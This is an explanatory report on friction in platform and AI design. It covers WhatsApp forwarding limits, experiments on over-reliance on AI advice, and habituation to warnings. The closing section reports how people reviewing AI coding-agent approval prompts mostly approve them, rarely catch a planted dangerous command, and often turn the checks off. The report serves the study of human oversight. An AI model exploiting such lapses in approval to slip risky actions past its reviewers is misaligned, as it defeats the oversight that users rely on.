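| April 2020 | one, for much-forwarded messages | 256 | 256 |
| November 2022 | five, for a new message | 1,024 | 5,120 |

(Reach is the number of chats times the size of the largest group, counting nobody twice.)

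The last row shows how easily a change elsewhere in the app can cancel a limit. In November 2022, WhatsApp (2022) announced groups of up to 1,024 people, so five forwards could again reach as many people as 20 had in 2018. The company had partly offset this in April, when it said people could send an already forwarded message to only one group at a time, as Digital Trends reported. But the first person to forward a new message can still pick five groups.

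None of these limits stops a sender from forwarding a message to more chats, because the sender can repeat the action. Repeating it takes a lot of manual effort, as MacRumors (2020) pointed out. Sending a message to 100 groups takes five rounds with a limit of 20 chats, 20 rounds with a limit of five, and 100 rounds with a limit of one.

### The company's figures

In April 2020 WhatsApp wrote that total forwards had fallen by 25% worldwide after its earlier limits. Later that month, a few weeks after the one-chat rule began, a WhatsApp spokesperson said in a statement that NDTV quoted in full that highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%. Both figures come only from the company, and neither compares users who had the limit with similar users who did not.

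The 25% drop in forwarding is smaller than one might expect, given that the worldwide limit fell by three quarters between the test and January 2019. Either most people were already forwarding to only a few chats, or the most frequent forwarders got around the limit by forwarding the same message several times. If the first explanation is right, the limit didn't affect most users, which is a point in its favour.

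The 70% fall may overstate the rule's effect. WhatsApp introduced the rule because forwarding had risen significantly in the preceding weeks, so part of the fall may have been the end of a surge. The figure would also exclude messages from people who found a way to reset the count, even if they were sending as many as before.

Neither number measures misinformation. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so the company can count forwards but can't check whether the messages are true. In the same post, it acknowledged that people also forward helpful information, funny videos and prayers.

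Liu and colleagues collected over five million messages from 5,953 groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, where 3,500 people agreed to share data from their phones. Messages with a forwarding count of five or more made up about 1.5% of the total, so the strictest limit, the one-chat rule, affects only a small part of the traffic. A professional fact-checker reviewed 2,019 much-forwarded items from late 2023, applied the labels misinformation, hate speech or propaganda 628 times, and classed 1,149 items as ordinary, such as good-morning greetings, advertisements and religious messages. In this sample, the one-chat rule slowed nearly two ordinary items for each harmful one.

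### Slowing a message and stopping it

How far a message travels depends mostly on R, the average number of new people each recipient forwards it to. At step n, the message reaches Rⁿ new people.

In a hypothetical example, each person who receives a message passes it on to an average of R new people, and each step of forwarding takes two hours. If R is 3, the message reaches a million new people at about the 13th step, on the second day. If a limit cuts R to 1.5, the message still reaches a million new people, but at about the 34th step, on the third day. The message dies out only if R falls below one, because each step then reaches fewer new people than the last. At R = 0.8, one sender leads to four more readers on average.

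The same cut in sharing can therefore have very different results. In surveys, accuracy reminders reduced sharing of false headlines by about 10%. A reduction of that size delays a message with an R of 3 by little more than one step, but it lowers an R of 1.05 to 0.945, which is enough to end the message's spread.

Groups make it hard to get R below one. If everybody obeys the one-chat rule but always forwards to a full group of 256 strangers, the message keeps spreading as long as more than one reader in 256 forwards it. In groups of 1,024, the threshold falls to one in 1,024. Even a very low limit on the number of chats does little about this.

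Delay can still stop a message if people lose interest in it. In the example above, suppose nobody cares about the story after two days, or 24 steps. With an R of 3, it has passed a million readers by then, but with an R of 1.5 it has reached only about 50,000 and spreads no further. A false claim about a polling station is useless to its author the day after the election, so slowing it by a few days can be as good as stopping it. Delay is less likely to stop a false claim about vaccines, which may interest people for years.

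### A simulation of political groups in three countries

The best-known test of the limit is a simulation in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019). The researchers joined 414 public groups that discussed politics in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia, all through open invitation links. They tracked 784,000 different images from 60 days before each country's election until 15 days after it. They chose images because people usually pass them on unaltered, so software can recognise the copies.

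About a fifth of the images appeared more than once. Of these, 80% lasted no more than two days, but a few were still circulating after two months. The most popular images reached more than 100 groups. On average, groups were only about three links apart, where a link means that two groups share a member.

Melo and colleagues then simulated a message spreading through these networks like a disease. Each user is in one of three states:

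- susceptible, if the message has not reached any of their groups;
- exposed, if they have received it but not shared it;
- infected, if they have started to share it.

At each step an exposed user becomes infected with probability β, and an infected user shares the message with probability α. Sharing sends the message to at most φ groups and exposes everyone in them. In the main runs α and β were both 0.1, and the researchers compared limits of 5, 20 and 256.

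Under all three limits, the message reached practically the whole network within about 60 steps, though the lower limits slowed it. Melo and colleagues report a reduction in speed by a factor of ten in their results section, but a delay of up to a factor of 100, compared with the limit of 256, in their conclusion. They conclude that the limits delay misinformation but don't stop highly contagious content from spreading through public groups.

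The second half of that conclusion follows partly from the model's assumptions. In the main runs, nobody ever loses interest and each run continues until everyone is infected, so no limit above zero could have stopped a message. More realistic runs gave each message a fixed lifetime. With a limit of five, a message active for 100 steps still exposed more than half of the users, and one active for 150 steps infected almost all of them. But the researchers report these runs only for a limit of five, so the results don't show how many short-lived messages the lower limit kept people from seeing.

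The steps are also hard to convert into hours, because the results varied widely when the researchers used the timing of real posts. In India, where they found more automated, spam-like posting, one version exposed 60% of users within 200 minutes. In Indonesia, it took more than two weeks to infect 80%.

Melo and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how well messages spread, since they left out all the private chats through which a message could also travel. Those chats would add routes, but the results still may not be a lower bound, because members of political groups are probably keener to forward political images than the average member of a family chat. A message might well slow down once it leaves the activists.

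### Spread after the limits

Nobody outside the company has published a trial that randomly assigns a forwarding limit to some users and not others. The later studies describe how messages spread with the limits in force.

Liu and colleagues estimated how widely messages branch, using data from October 2023 to June 2024. They could see when a message appeared in a sampled group but not who had brought it there, so they inferred its likely path from the timing. They then estimated what kind of complete forwarding tree would produce the paths they saw, assuming their sample covered about 2% of all groups. On average, a message without a label went from each group to 2.85 others. The figure was 3.47 for ordinary messages with a high forwarding count, 3.68 for misinformation, 3.78 for hate speech and 3.82 for propaganda.

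These differences add up over four or five steps. An earlier draft of *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* estimated that harmful messages reached about five times as many people as normal messages, and nearly twice as many as normal messages that people had also forwarded many times.

All the averages are well above one, so messages were still spreading four years after the strictest limit. But the method overstates how contagious a typical message is, because it leaves out every message that appeared in only one sampled group. When researchers see 2% of groups, a message has to spread quite far to appear in two of them. The figures also count groups, not people, so they can't replace R in the example above. There is no comparable estimate from before 2018, so they can't show how much more messages would have spread without the limits.

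### Getting round the limit

The simplest way to evade the limit is to save a picture and send it again as a new one. Fact-checkers in Brazil had noticed people doing this by July 2018, according to Poynter (2018). It removed the "forwarded" label. Because the 2020 rule depends on the forwarding count, it should also reset the limit for a much-forwarded picture to five chats.

*Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 political groups in Brazil and found the limits easy to circumvent. The researchers searched for other copies of media that WhatsApp had labelled as forwarded many times, and 59% of those copies had no such label. Some of them must be unlabelled for innocent reasons, because a copy only two forwards from its source should have no label, even if another copy of the same picture has been forwarded twenty times. The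 59% therefore measures how much viral material the rule misses, and only some of that is deliberate evasion.

Organised campaigns have less need to evade the count, because they can post to many groups at once. A team that posts a new video directly in 1,000 groups creates 1,000 copies that nobody has forwarded. If each group has 200 members and nobody is in two of them, the video could reach 200,000 people before anyone forwards it. Even if R is only 0.8 from then on, the total comes to a million. If one person had sent the same video to one friend, the limit might have stopped it after a handful of viewers.

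The extra effort also matters less to such a team. Repeating an action twenty times is tedious for one person with a phone, but not for a script or twenty paid workers. Fabrício Benevenuto, who worked on the 2019 simulation, told Poynter (2019) that dozens of new memes about a candidate appeared the day after the candidate did something. He suspected that professionals made them and that activists in the public groups then passed them on.

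This continued under the stricter rules. Kansaon, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *From Fake News to Real Protests*, analysed 13 million messages from 1,444 Brazilian political groups between July 2022 and January 2023, a period that included a presidential election. They found a good deal of coordination in the spread of news messages, 26% of which came from misinformation sites. Coordinated accounts also helped to organise protests and attacks against the election result. The limit is probably more effective at restraining ordinary users who forward messages on impulse than the people with the strongest motive to mislead them.

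### What to do with the time

When the one-chat rule began, MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) described the idea as giving truth a chance to catch up with falsehoods. That can happen only if someone checks the story during the delay and the correction reaches the people who would otherwise believe it.

*Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil*, an account by researchers who monitored political groups from 2018 to 2023, notes that fact-checkers had already debunked most of the messages by the time people shared them in those groups. The corrections had little or no effect there. Fact-checkers therefore don't need the extra time that slowing such messages further would give them.

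To connect the two, the researchers propose that the app store digital fingerprints of images that fact-checkers have found to be false. When a user was about to send one of these images, the phone would recognise it and either show a warning or restrict forwarding. Because the check would happen on the phone, the company would not have to read anybody's messages. An earlier paper on the proposal, *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020), concedes that restricting known fakes can help only to a degree and depends on the work of outside fact-checkers. The proposal would also make the company responsible for a list of forbidden or suspect pictures, which the plain forwarding limit avoids.

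Melo and colleagues suggest that turning off forwarding for a message early in its spread would prevent most of the later sharing. In their simulation, there was a period around step 50 when many users had received a message but not yet shared it. A lower forwarding limit makes this period longer, but the benefit comes from turning off forwarding during it.

Elections allow a cruder approach because the period of greatest danger is known in advance. WhatsApp delayed the launch of Communities, a feature that links many groups together, in Brazil until after the 2022 vote, according to Global Voices' *WhatsApp postpones Brazil launch of new Communities feature until after elections* (2022). Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has asked the company to go further by switching off Communities, shrinking broadcast lists to 50 people and adding a prompt before each forward. These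 measures would apply only from a month before an election until a month after it, which would limit the inconvenience to people using WhatsApp for everyday purposes such as organising a football team.

### Can fewer messages leave people better informed?

Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2018) argue in *Learning through the Grapevine* that a forwarding limit can help people learn the truth even if it slows true and false messages equally, because messages become less reliable as they travel. They mention a tweet inviting people to a street-fashion shoot at Oxford Circus in London, which turned within minutes into a warning about a gunman.

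In their model a message answers a yes-or-no question, and each person who relays it may change the answer by accident or on purpose. If the chance of a change is 5% in either direction, the probability that a message is still right after T relays is

½ + ½·(0.9)^T.

That is 95% after one relay, 67% after ten and 52% after thirty, which is barely better than a coin toss. In principle, a reader could still learn something by counting the answers in a great many of these messages. But the counts differ so little that they are useless if there is any uncertainty about how often people distort each answer.

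A forwarding limit reduces distant messages more than near ones. Suppose a reader hears from sources up to five steps away, and the number of sources triples with each step. Two thirds of the messages then come from the farthest step. If a limit reduces the growth to 50% per step, that share falls to 38%. The reader gets far fewer messages, but a larger proportion of them are reliable.

Jackson and colleagues find that limiting the length of the chain directly is better, where a platform can do it. WhatsApp's one-chat rule comes close, because it applies only after a message has been forwarded several times. However, their argument fits rumours that people retell in their own words better than it fits messages sent with the forward button, which makes exact copies. A doctored photograph is as false at the first forward as at the thirtieth, so shortening the chain does not make the copies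 people still receive more accurate.

### Friction aimed at a combined effect

A forwarding limit can work without making anyone reconsider, unlike a waiting period for gun purchases or a prompt before sharing. A user who is certain that a story is true and forwards it at every opportunity can still reach fewer people than before. The limit may therefore work on people whom prompts can't help, such as those who sincerely believe a false story.

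A forwarding limit also has a different justification. Someone who forwards a joke to twenty groups has usually made no mistake, and the harm comes from the combined effect of millions of such choices. Fears about gradual disempowerment concern a similar combined effect. The asymmetric paternalism test of Camerer and colleagues is of little use here, because the limit mostly benefits people other than those it slows down.

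That makes the limit hard to defend to any particular user. A volunteer who needs to warn forty neighbourhood groups about a flood must repeat the action eight times, and will never meet the people the same rule protected from a rumour. WhatsApp also has mixed motives, since people like large groups and easy sharing, and Telegram, a rival app, allows groups of up to 200,000. The Brazilian researchers argue that some of WhatsApp's restrictions ended up being for show, because the company later added larger groups and Communities. Limiting a combined effect requires tracking every route that contributes to it, and WhatsApp's published figures cover only the forward button.

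## Experiments with friction in AI tools

Friction in AI tools, unlike a forwarding limit, is usually meant to make people think before they use the AI's output. It mainly targets over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Researchers have tested delays, compulsory questions and engagement gates, mostly in sessions of an hour or less.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

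Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and enforced pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. One design made people answer first and let them revise after seeing the suggestion. A second hid the suggestion behind a button, and a third delayed it by 30 seconds.

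When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion and explanation picked the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time. Friction lowered this to 48% and raised the share of correct picks from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so friction restored only part of the lost accuracy. The three friction designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

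Friction also made almost no difference to accuracy over all the questions (57% correct with friction, compared with 56% without). These averages imply that people did slightly worse with friction when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. If that small loss is real, friction improved overall accuracy only because this AI was wrong so often. With the same gains and losses, friction would have no net effect on accuracy for an AI that was wrong about one time in five, and would lower accuracy by around four points for one that was wrong one time in twenty. Friction could still be worthwhile if some mistakes are much worse than others, as when paying a forged invoice costs a firm much more than checking a genuine one twice.

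Buçinca and colleagues' evidence that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most is weaker than the frequent citations of this trade-off suggest. People found the friction designs significantly more complex, but were nearly as willing to use them often (3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.8, not a significant difference). The main evidence for the trade-off is that people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, but this correlation could simply arise because people who trust an AI follow its advice.

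Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that friction helped those people less, at least on the full task of choosing both ingredients.

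Making answers easier to check may work as well as making them harder to accept. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), 264 people used an AI's suggestions to find the shortest path through a network, and another 210 used them to correct spelling and grammar. Some saw only part of the explanation, so they had to work out the rest. They accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but according to *AI Watchdog*, showing the complete solution worked even better. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task.

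### A gate that opens when the writer has an argument

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested an engagement gate on 398 people, who each wrote at least 200 words about the four-day working week. Everyone received the same four research summaries, two favourable and two critical.

The writing assistant, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had two modes. In teaching mode it helped people develop their own ideas but would not draft the essay. In writing mode it produced text on request. The researchers compared four groups:

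- the unaided group had no AI;
- the standard group had writing mode from the start;
- the gated group began in teaching mode, and could switch to writing mode once their draft contained a position and an argument for it;
- the timed group also began in teaching mode, but each person could switch after the time it had taken one particular member of the gated group, whatever they had written by then.

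A language model checked whether each draft in the gated group qualified. A complete position filled half of a progress ring and a complete supporting argument filled the other half, with partial credit for unfinished ones. The standard was easy to meet, since a sentence or two could contain both.

Afterwards everyone judged eight short AI-written passages about the same research, half of which contained an error. Nobody had AI help for this part.

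| Group | AI's exact wording, share of essay | Prompts per person | Minutes writing | Minutes judging passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | none | none | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Standard | 47% | 3.4 | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| Gated | 27% | 7.7 | 28.0 | 17.4 |
| Timed | 25% | 5.4 | 27.6 | 20.3 |

(Averages from Su and colleagues.)

People in the gated group copied much less than those in the standard group, although they consulted the AI more than twice as often. They sent 81% of their prompts to teaching mode. Unlocking writing mode did not switch people to it automatically, and only 46 of the 98 who unlocked it ever sent it a prompt. The default may have mattered, as it does with cancellation rights, because writers stayed in teaching mode unless they switched.

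The comparison with the standard group can't isolate the effect of the gate, because the standard group never had a teaching mode. People may have copied less because they started with an assistant that would not write for them. A group with both modes open from the beginning, and teaching mode as the default, would have shown how much the gate contributed.

The gated group also judged the passages almost five minutes faster than the standard group, with no significant difference in accuracy. Su and colleagues suggest that thinking about the subject early helped people judge what an AI later wrote about it. But the unaided group did all its own thinking and still took 21 minutes, which this explanation doesn't account for.

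The gate also did not clearly make people better at finding errors. When people spotted a flaw, those in the gated group identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% in the standard group. Out of all the flaws, including those they missed, the gated group spotted and correctly identified 44% and the standard group 38%, but that difference was not significant. The gated group's essays also contained significantly fewer counterclaims, so people who had to settle on a position early may have considered the other side less.

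### What waiting alone achieved

The timed group shows that elapsed time is a poor measure of thought. Of the 60 people in it who received the unlock, 38 (63%) had not yet written both a position and an argument when it came, including 16 who had written nothing. Some of them may have been reading the research or planning, but a system that goes by elapsed time can't distinguish them from people who weren't thinking about the task. Likewise, a three-day wait before an AI system takes over a firm's payments would end on schedule even if the manager had not looked at a single invoice.

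Even so, the timed group copied no more of the AI's wording than the gated group and spent about as long writing, so neither measure favors the gate. The gated group did better on other measures, sending more prompts and judging the passages about three minutes faster.

However, the comparison has serious flaws. Of the 94 people in the timed group, 34 never received the unlock. Twelve finished their essays before it was due, eight had a counterpart in the gated group who never met the criteria, and 14 missed it because a software fault stopped the timer at 20 minutes. Su and colleagues also recruited the timed group after the other three, so the two friction groups may have differed from the start.

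The missing unlocks probably make the gate's effect on copying look smaller than it was. People without writing mode had little AI text to copy, which lowers the timed group's average. If those 34 copied nothing, the other 60 averaged 38%. The same calculation gives 30% for people in the gated group who unlocked writing mode. These averages are upper limits, and people who got the unlock may differ from those who didn't, but it remains possible that the gate reduced copying more than the timer did.

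### How people felt about the gate

People in the gated group reported more effort than those in the standard group (5.2 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale), but they were not significantly more frustrated. The two groups also did not differ significantly in their ratings of control over the writing, satisfaction with the result, or willingness to publish it under their own name. All three groups that used AI gave nearly the same rating, a little over 3 out of 7, when asked whether the way the AI helped them had disrupted their work.

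This suggests that people will accept a well-designed gate, at least for an hour. The AI never refused participants completely, and the ring showed how close they were to unlocking the rest. But they received $30 for the session, and the software blocked them from pasting text from other windows. An impatient writer at home could bypass the gate in seconds by opening another chatbot.

### A few seconds of delay

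Shorter delays may change what people think of an AI's answers but not how people work. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot that started to reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants used it for small writing and advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend considering a career change.

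The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied and pasted. The same model wrote all the answers, but people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated them about a third of a point more thoughtful on a seven-point scale than people who waited 2 seconds did. People who waited 9 seconds also found the answers more useful than the 2-second group did.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, only five described using the time productively, for example to plan their next question. Almost a third thought the AI was "thinking" or processing. A delay meant to make users more careful could therefore make them less careful, by giving them the impression that the AI had already taken care. Tan and colleagues found no significant effect on trust, so their study doesn't show that this happens.

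Only 7% of the people who noticed the delay described it as frustrating or disruptive. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study may have made better use of their 30-second wait because they had a photograph in front of them and a question to answer, whereas someone who has asked a chatbot to write a slogan has less to do while they wait.

### Six ways to slow a chatbot

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six designs by having 24 people try all of them. Each person also wrote one text with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. The texts were only 50 to 80 words long, on subjects such as nuclear power and universal basic income.

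| Version | What it required | Added workload | Added sense of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | a prompt of at least 20 words, for a reply about half as long | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Timer Lockout | moving a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Elenchus | answering questions, since the chatbot gave no answers | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Less is More | working with one sentence per reply | 4.6 | 1.4 |
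| Hold Reveal | holding down four keys to read the reply | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| User Echo | drafting an answer before seeing the chatbot's | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Writing alone | no chatbot | 3.4 | 2.7 |

(Average increases over the ordinary chatbot, from Chen and Gero. Workload comes from a standard questionnaire, and people rated ownership from 1 to 5.)

All six designs increased workload, time and people's sense that the text was their own. But writing without the chatbot gave people the strongest sense of ownership, took less time than any of the six designs, and felt like less work than five of them. For a text this short, someone who cares about ownership would do better to write it without the chatbot. Friction might compare more favourably on a longer task, where people need the AI's help more.

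Su and colleagues found no significant difference in participants' sense of ownership, perhaps because each participant saw only one version and rated whether they would publish the essay under their own name. Chen and Gero's participants tried eight versions in a row and could probably guess what the researchers hoped to see.

Some designs helped memory more than others. After a set of arithmetic problems, people tried to reproduce what they had written. They recalled 38% of the text they had written with the ordinary chatbot and 88% of what they had written alone. Every design except User Echo improved recall significantly, and Elenchus raised it by 40 percentage points. When people had to pick out their own sentence from three decoys, only Elenchus and Less is More made a significant difference.

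Of the six designs, User Echo comes closest to having people answer first, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. It was the easiest to use but helped memory the least. Chen and Gero suggest that it helped less because the chatbot still gave people finished prose after they had contributed an idea, and they could adopt that prose without reading it closely. With Elenchus and Less is More, people had to put the text together themselves.

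One participant padded prompts with strings of single letters to reach the 20-word minimum, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Any gate that measures quantity encourages this kind of evasion. Su and colleagues' gate checked for an argument instead, which is harder to produce by accident, but a careless argument could easily satisfy it.

Chen and Gero also considered hiding each reply until after a long wait. They dropped the idea before the experiment because it seemed out of proportion to a brief exchange and risked feeling punitive. This was a design judgement, so it is little evidence of how people would react to a long wait before a rare and important decision.

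### The people who resist most

Friction suits some people and infuriates others, a difference that averages can hide. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) watched six designers use an AI tool to develop ideas for student products. The designers first saw the tool's ideas in full, then with every second word missing, then with the words appearing slowly one at a time, and finally as cryptic metaphors.

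Some designers used the friction well. One came up with her own ideas while the AI's words appeared, then compared the two. She also found the metaphors liberating. The designer whose habits most resembled over-reliance had pasted the AI's ideas word for word when there was no friction, and rejected every form of it: "I don't like it at all. It's just annoying."

With only six participants, the study can illustrate this contrast but not measure it. Everyone also encountered the designs in the same order, so fatigue may explain why one designer gave up on the metaphors, which came last. And most people would dislike having half the words removed from a document, whether or not they enjoy thinking. Still, the contrast fits the psychiatric experiment, in which forcing people to think helped least when they did not enjoy thinking.

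Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that users should be able to turn friction off. This protects people for whom friction is only an obstacle, but the people who copy the most would presumably turn it off first. The researchers also recommend that products explain what the friction is for, which might persuade a few more people to keep it on.

### A warning or no answer at all

All the designs so far slow every user in the same way, but a system can instead reserve friction for the answers most likely to be wrong. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of this idea for decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Under selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the loan officer decides without it. Under selective friction, the officer sees the prediction with a yellow warning flag. Choosing between them resembles choosing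 whether to refuse a request or slow it down, but for a single answer.

They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model puts the probability that an applicant will repay at p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when the model gives a probability p of 0 or 1, and peaks at 1 when p is 0.5. The lender chooses a threshold above which the system intervenes. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the system would withhold or flag every prediction with p between about 0.32 and 0.68.

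Sargeant and colleagues analyse these designs under British law but do not test them on anyone. They are concerned that predictions are often less certain for groups that appear less in the lender's past data, so withholding uncertain predictions would send members of these groups to slower and less consistent manual review more often than other applicants. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender would struggle to justify withholding predictions as proportionate if flagging them could serve the same aim, because flagging keeps all applicants in the same process and discards no information.

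That makes selective friction easier to defend in court, but not necessarily better for applicants. An officer may ignore the flag or treat it as a reason to say no. If the model predicts that an applicant will repay but flags the prediction, a nervous or prejudiced officer may reject someone they would otherwise have approved. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which most human overrides of a model were either no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. They are unsure whether flags would improve decisions.

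Courts have tried something similar. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let sentencing judges see a computer-generated score for the risk of reoffending, provided that five written warnings accompanied it. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges can do little to evaluate the tool and the number influences them once they have seen it.

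A flag also depends on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. If an AI system gives a forged invoice a 99% probability of being genuine and approves it, no flag appears, and the absence of a flag may reassure an employee who might otherwise have caught the forgery.

### Questions about an AI's plan

AI systems often present a plan before starting a longer job. Reviewing that plan is the closest any of these experiments comes to the decision to delegate work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing or illogical step.

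Before the final review, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Others had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third group did both, and a control group answered no questions. People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who considered changes. But they did not do significantly better than the control group, so the experiment does not show that either kind of question works better than asking none. Doing both was no better, and participants thought the questions about changes were more helpful, even though they were less effective.

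A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, associates the questions about assumptions with less than half the odds of an accurate review, compared with no questions. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as consistent with their unadjusted figures, but in those figures the same group was the most accurate. The adjusted model may have the outcome coded backwards. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study is weak evidence for using any particular question.

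Approving one plan is also easier to study than approving hundreds of separate actions, where people may start to approve out of habit. Even the participants who reviewed plans could still reject each draft. None of these experiments asked anyone to give an AI system standing authority over later decisions. Most involved a meal, a short essay or a few paragraphs of office writing, and no participant had to live with the consequences.

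Many of the tasks also had a right answer. Researchers can plant an error in a plan and count how many people miss it. They can't test a firm's decision to automate its payments this way, because a manager who considers the decision carefully may still reasonably conclude that the AI should take over.

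## Why repeated confirmations stop working

The people in these experiments answered each kind of question only a few times. An AI system that works for a firm all day may need approval for hundreds of actions a week, and people stop reading prompts they see that often.

Repeated confirmations stop working partly because real problems are so rare that people learn to approve requests quickly. Suppose a firm's payment system requires an employee to approve 50 supplier payments a day, and one request in a thousand is a real problem, such as a forged invoice. An employee who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time and has a 78% chance of getting through a working week without a mistake. Reading each request for 20 seconds would take about five and a half hours per problem found. That may be time well spent if a forgery costs the firm 5,000, but the employee feels the tedium every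 day and may hear about the forgery months later, if at all.

Repeated confirmations also lose their effect through habituation, which doesn't require a decision to ignore them. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation as a form of learning. People form a mental model of a warning when they first see it, unconsciously compare later warnings with that model, and respond less when the two match. Someone who intends to read every prompt may therefore still stop taking them in.

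### Browser warnings

Computer-security researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through 7% of Firefox's malware warnings, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity.

The malware warnings were almost always right, whereas certificate warnings often had a harmless cause, such as a badly configured server. But false alarms can't fully explain the click-through rates, because Firefox users clicked through only 33% of certificate warnings. Firefox remembered the sites a user had accepted, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites, so its click-through rate leaves out warnings that people would probably have obeyed.

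In Chrome, the most common error accounted for 56% of certificate warnings. People clicked through it 82% of the time, typically in under two seconds. For expired certificates, which accounted for 18% of warnings, they clicked through 57% of the time and took about a second longer. Habituation would produce this pattern, though people may also pay more attention to an expired certificate because the site worked the day before.

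Google then redesigned Chrome's warning with plainer text and a bright button for leaving the site, and hid the option to continue behind a link. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that the share of warnings people obeyed rose from 37% to 62%, although surveys found that people still understood the threat poorly. A browser can steer everyone towards leaving because leaving is nearly always safe. Prompts from an AI agent have no similarly safe default, since rejecting a request may stop work the user wanted done.

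### Habituation over days and weeks

Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day they showed 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed in colour, symbol or movement. Attention fell during each session and from day to day, recovering only partly overnight.

They also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students, who downloaded apps to their own phones from a store the researchers had secretly built. They told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos. The share of risky apps that students rejected fell from 87% to 55% when the warning always looked the same, and to 76% when it kept changing.

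More than a third of these warnings listed a risky permission, so the decline can't be explained by risky permissions being rare. Students may have learned that the warnings didn't indicate real danger, because nothing bad happened to anyone who installed the apps. But that was true of both groups, so the difference between them suggests that habituation to the warning's appearance was at least partly responsible.

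Habituation can also spread from one message to another. In an online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that people who had grown used to a routine notification paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once, and were less likely to obey it. The effect was stronger when the notification and the warning looked alike, and general tiredness did not explain it. A 2025 paper with the same main title attributes the problem to people confusing warnings with the everyday notifications they routinely dismiss. People may therefore dismiss an important question from an AI system the first time they see it, because it looks like the many trivial ones they have already seen.

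### AI agents that ask before acting

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

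In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks while researchers replaced one ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

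Most of the failure was there from the start, although the drop from 17% to 5% looks like habituation. Testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts from their everyday work, not understood the command, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these prompts with an automatic check.

Many users stop answering prompts. In the same article, Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that automatic approval gradually becomes more common as users gain experience. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, but notes that some people may just be adjusting the default settings to their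 taste. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to a summary in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Some of them may have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems instead.

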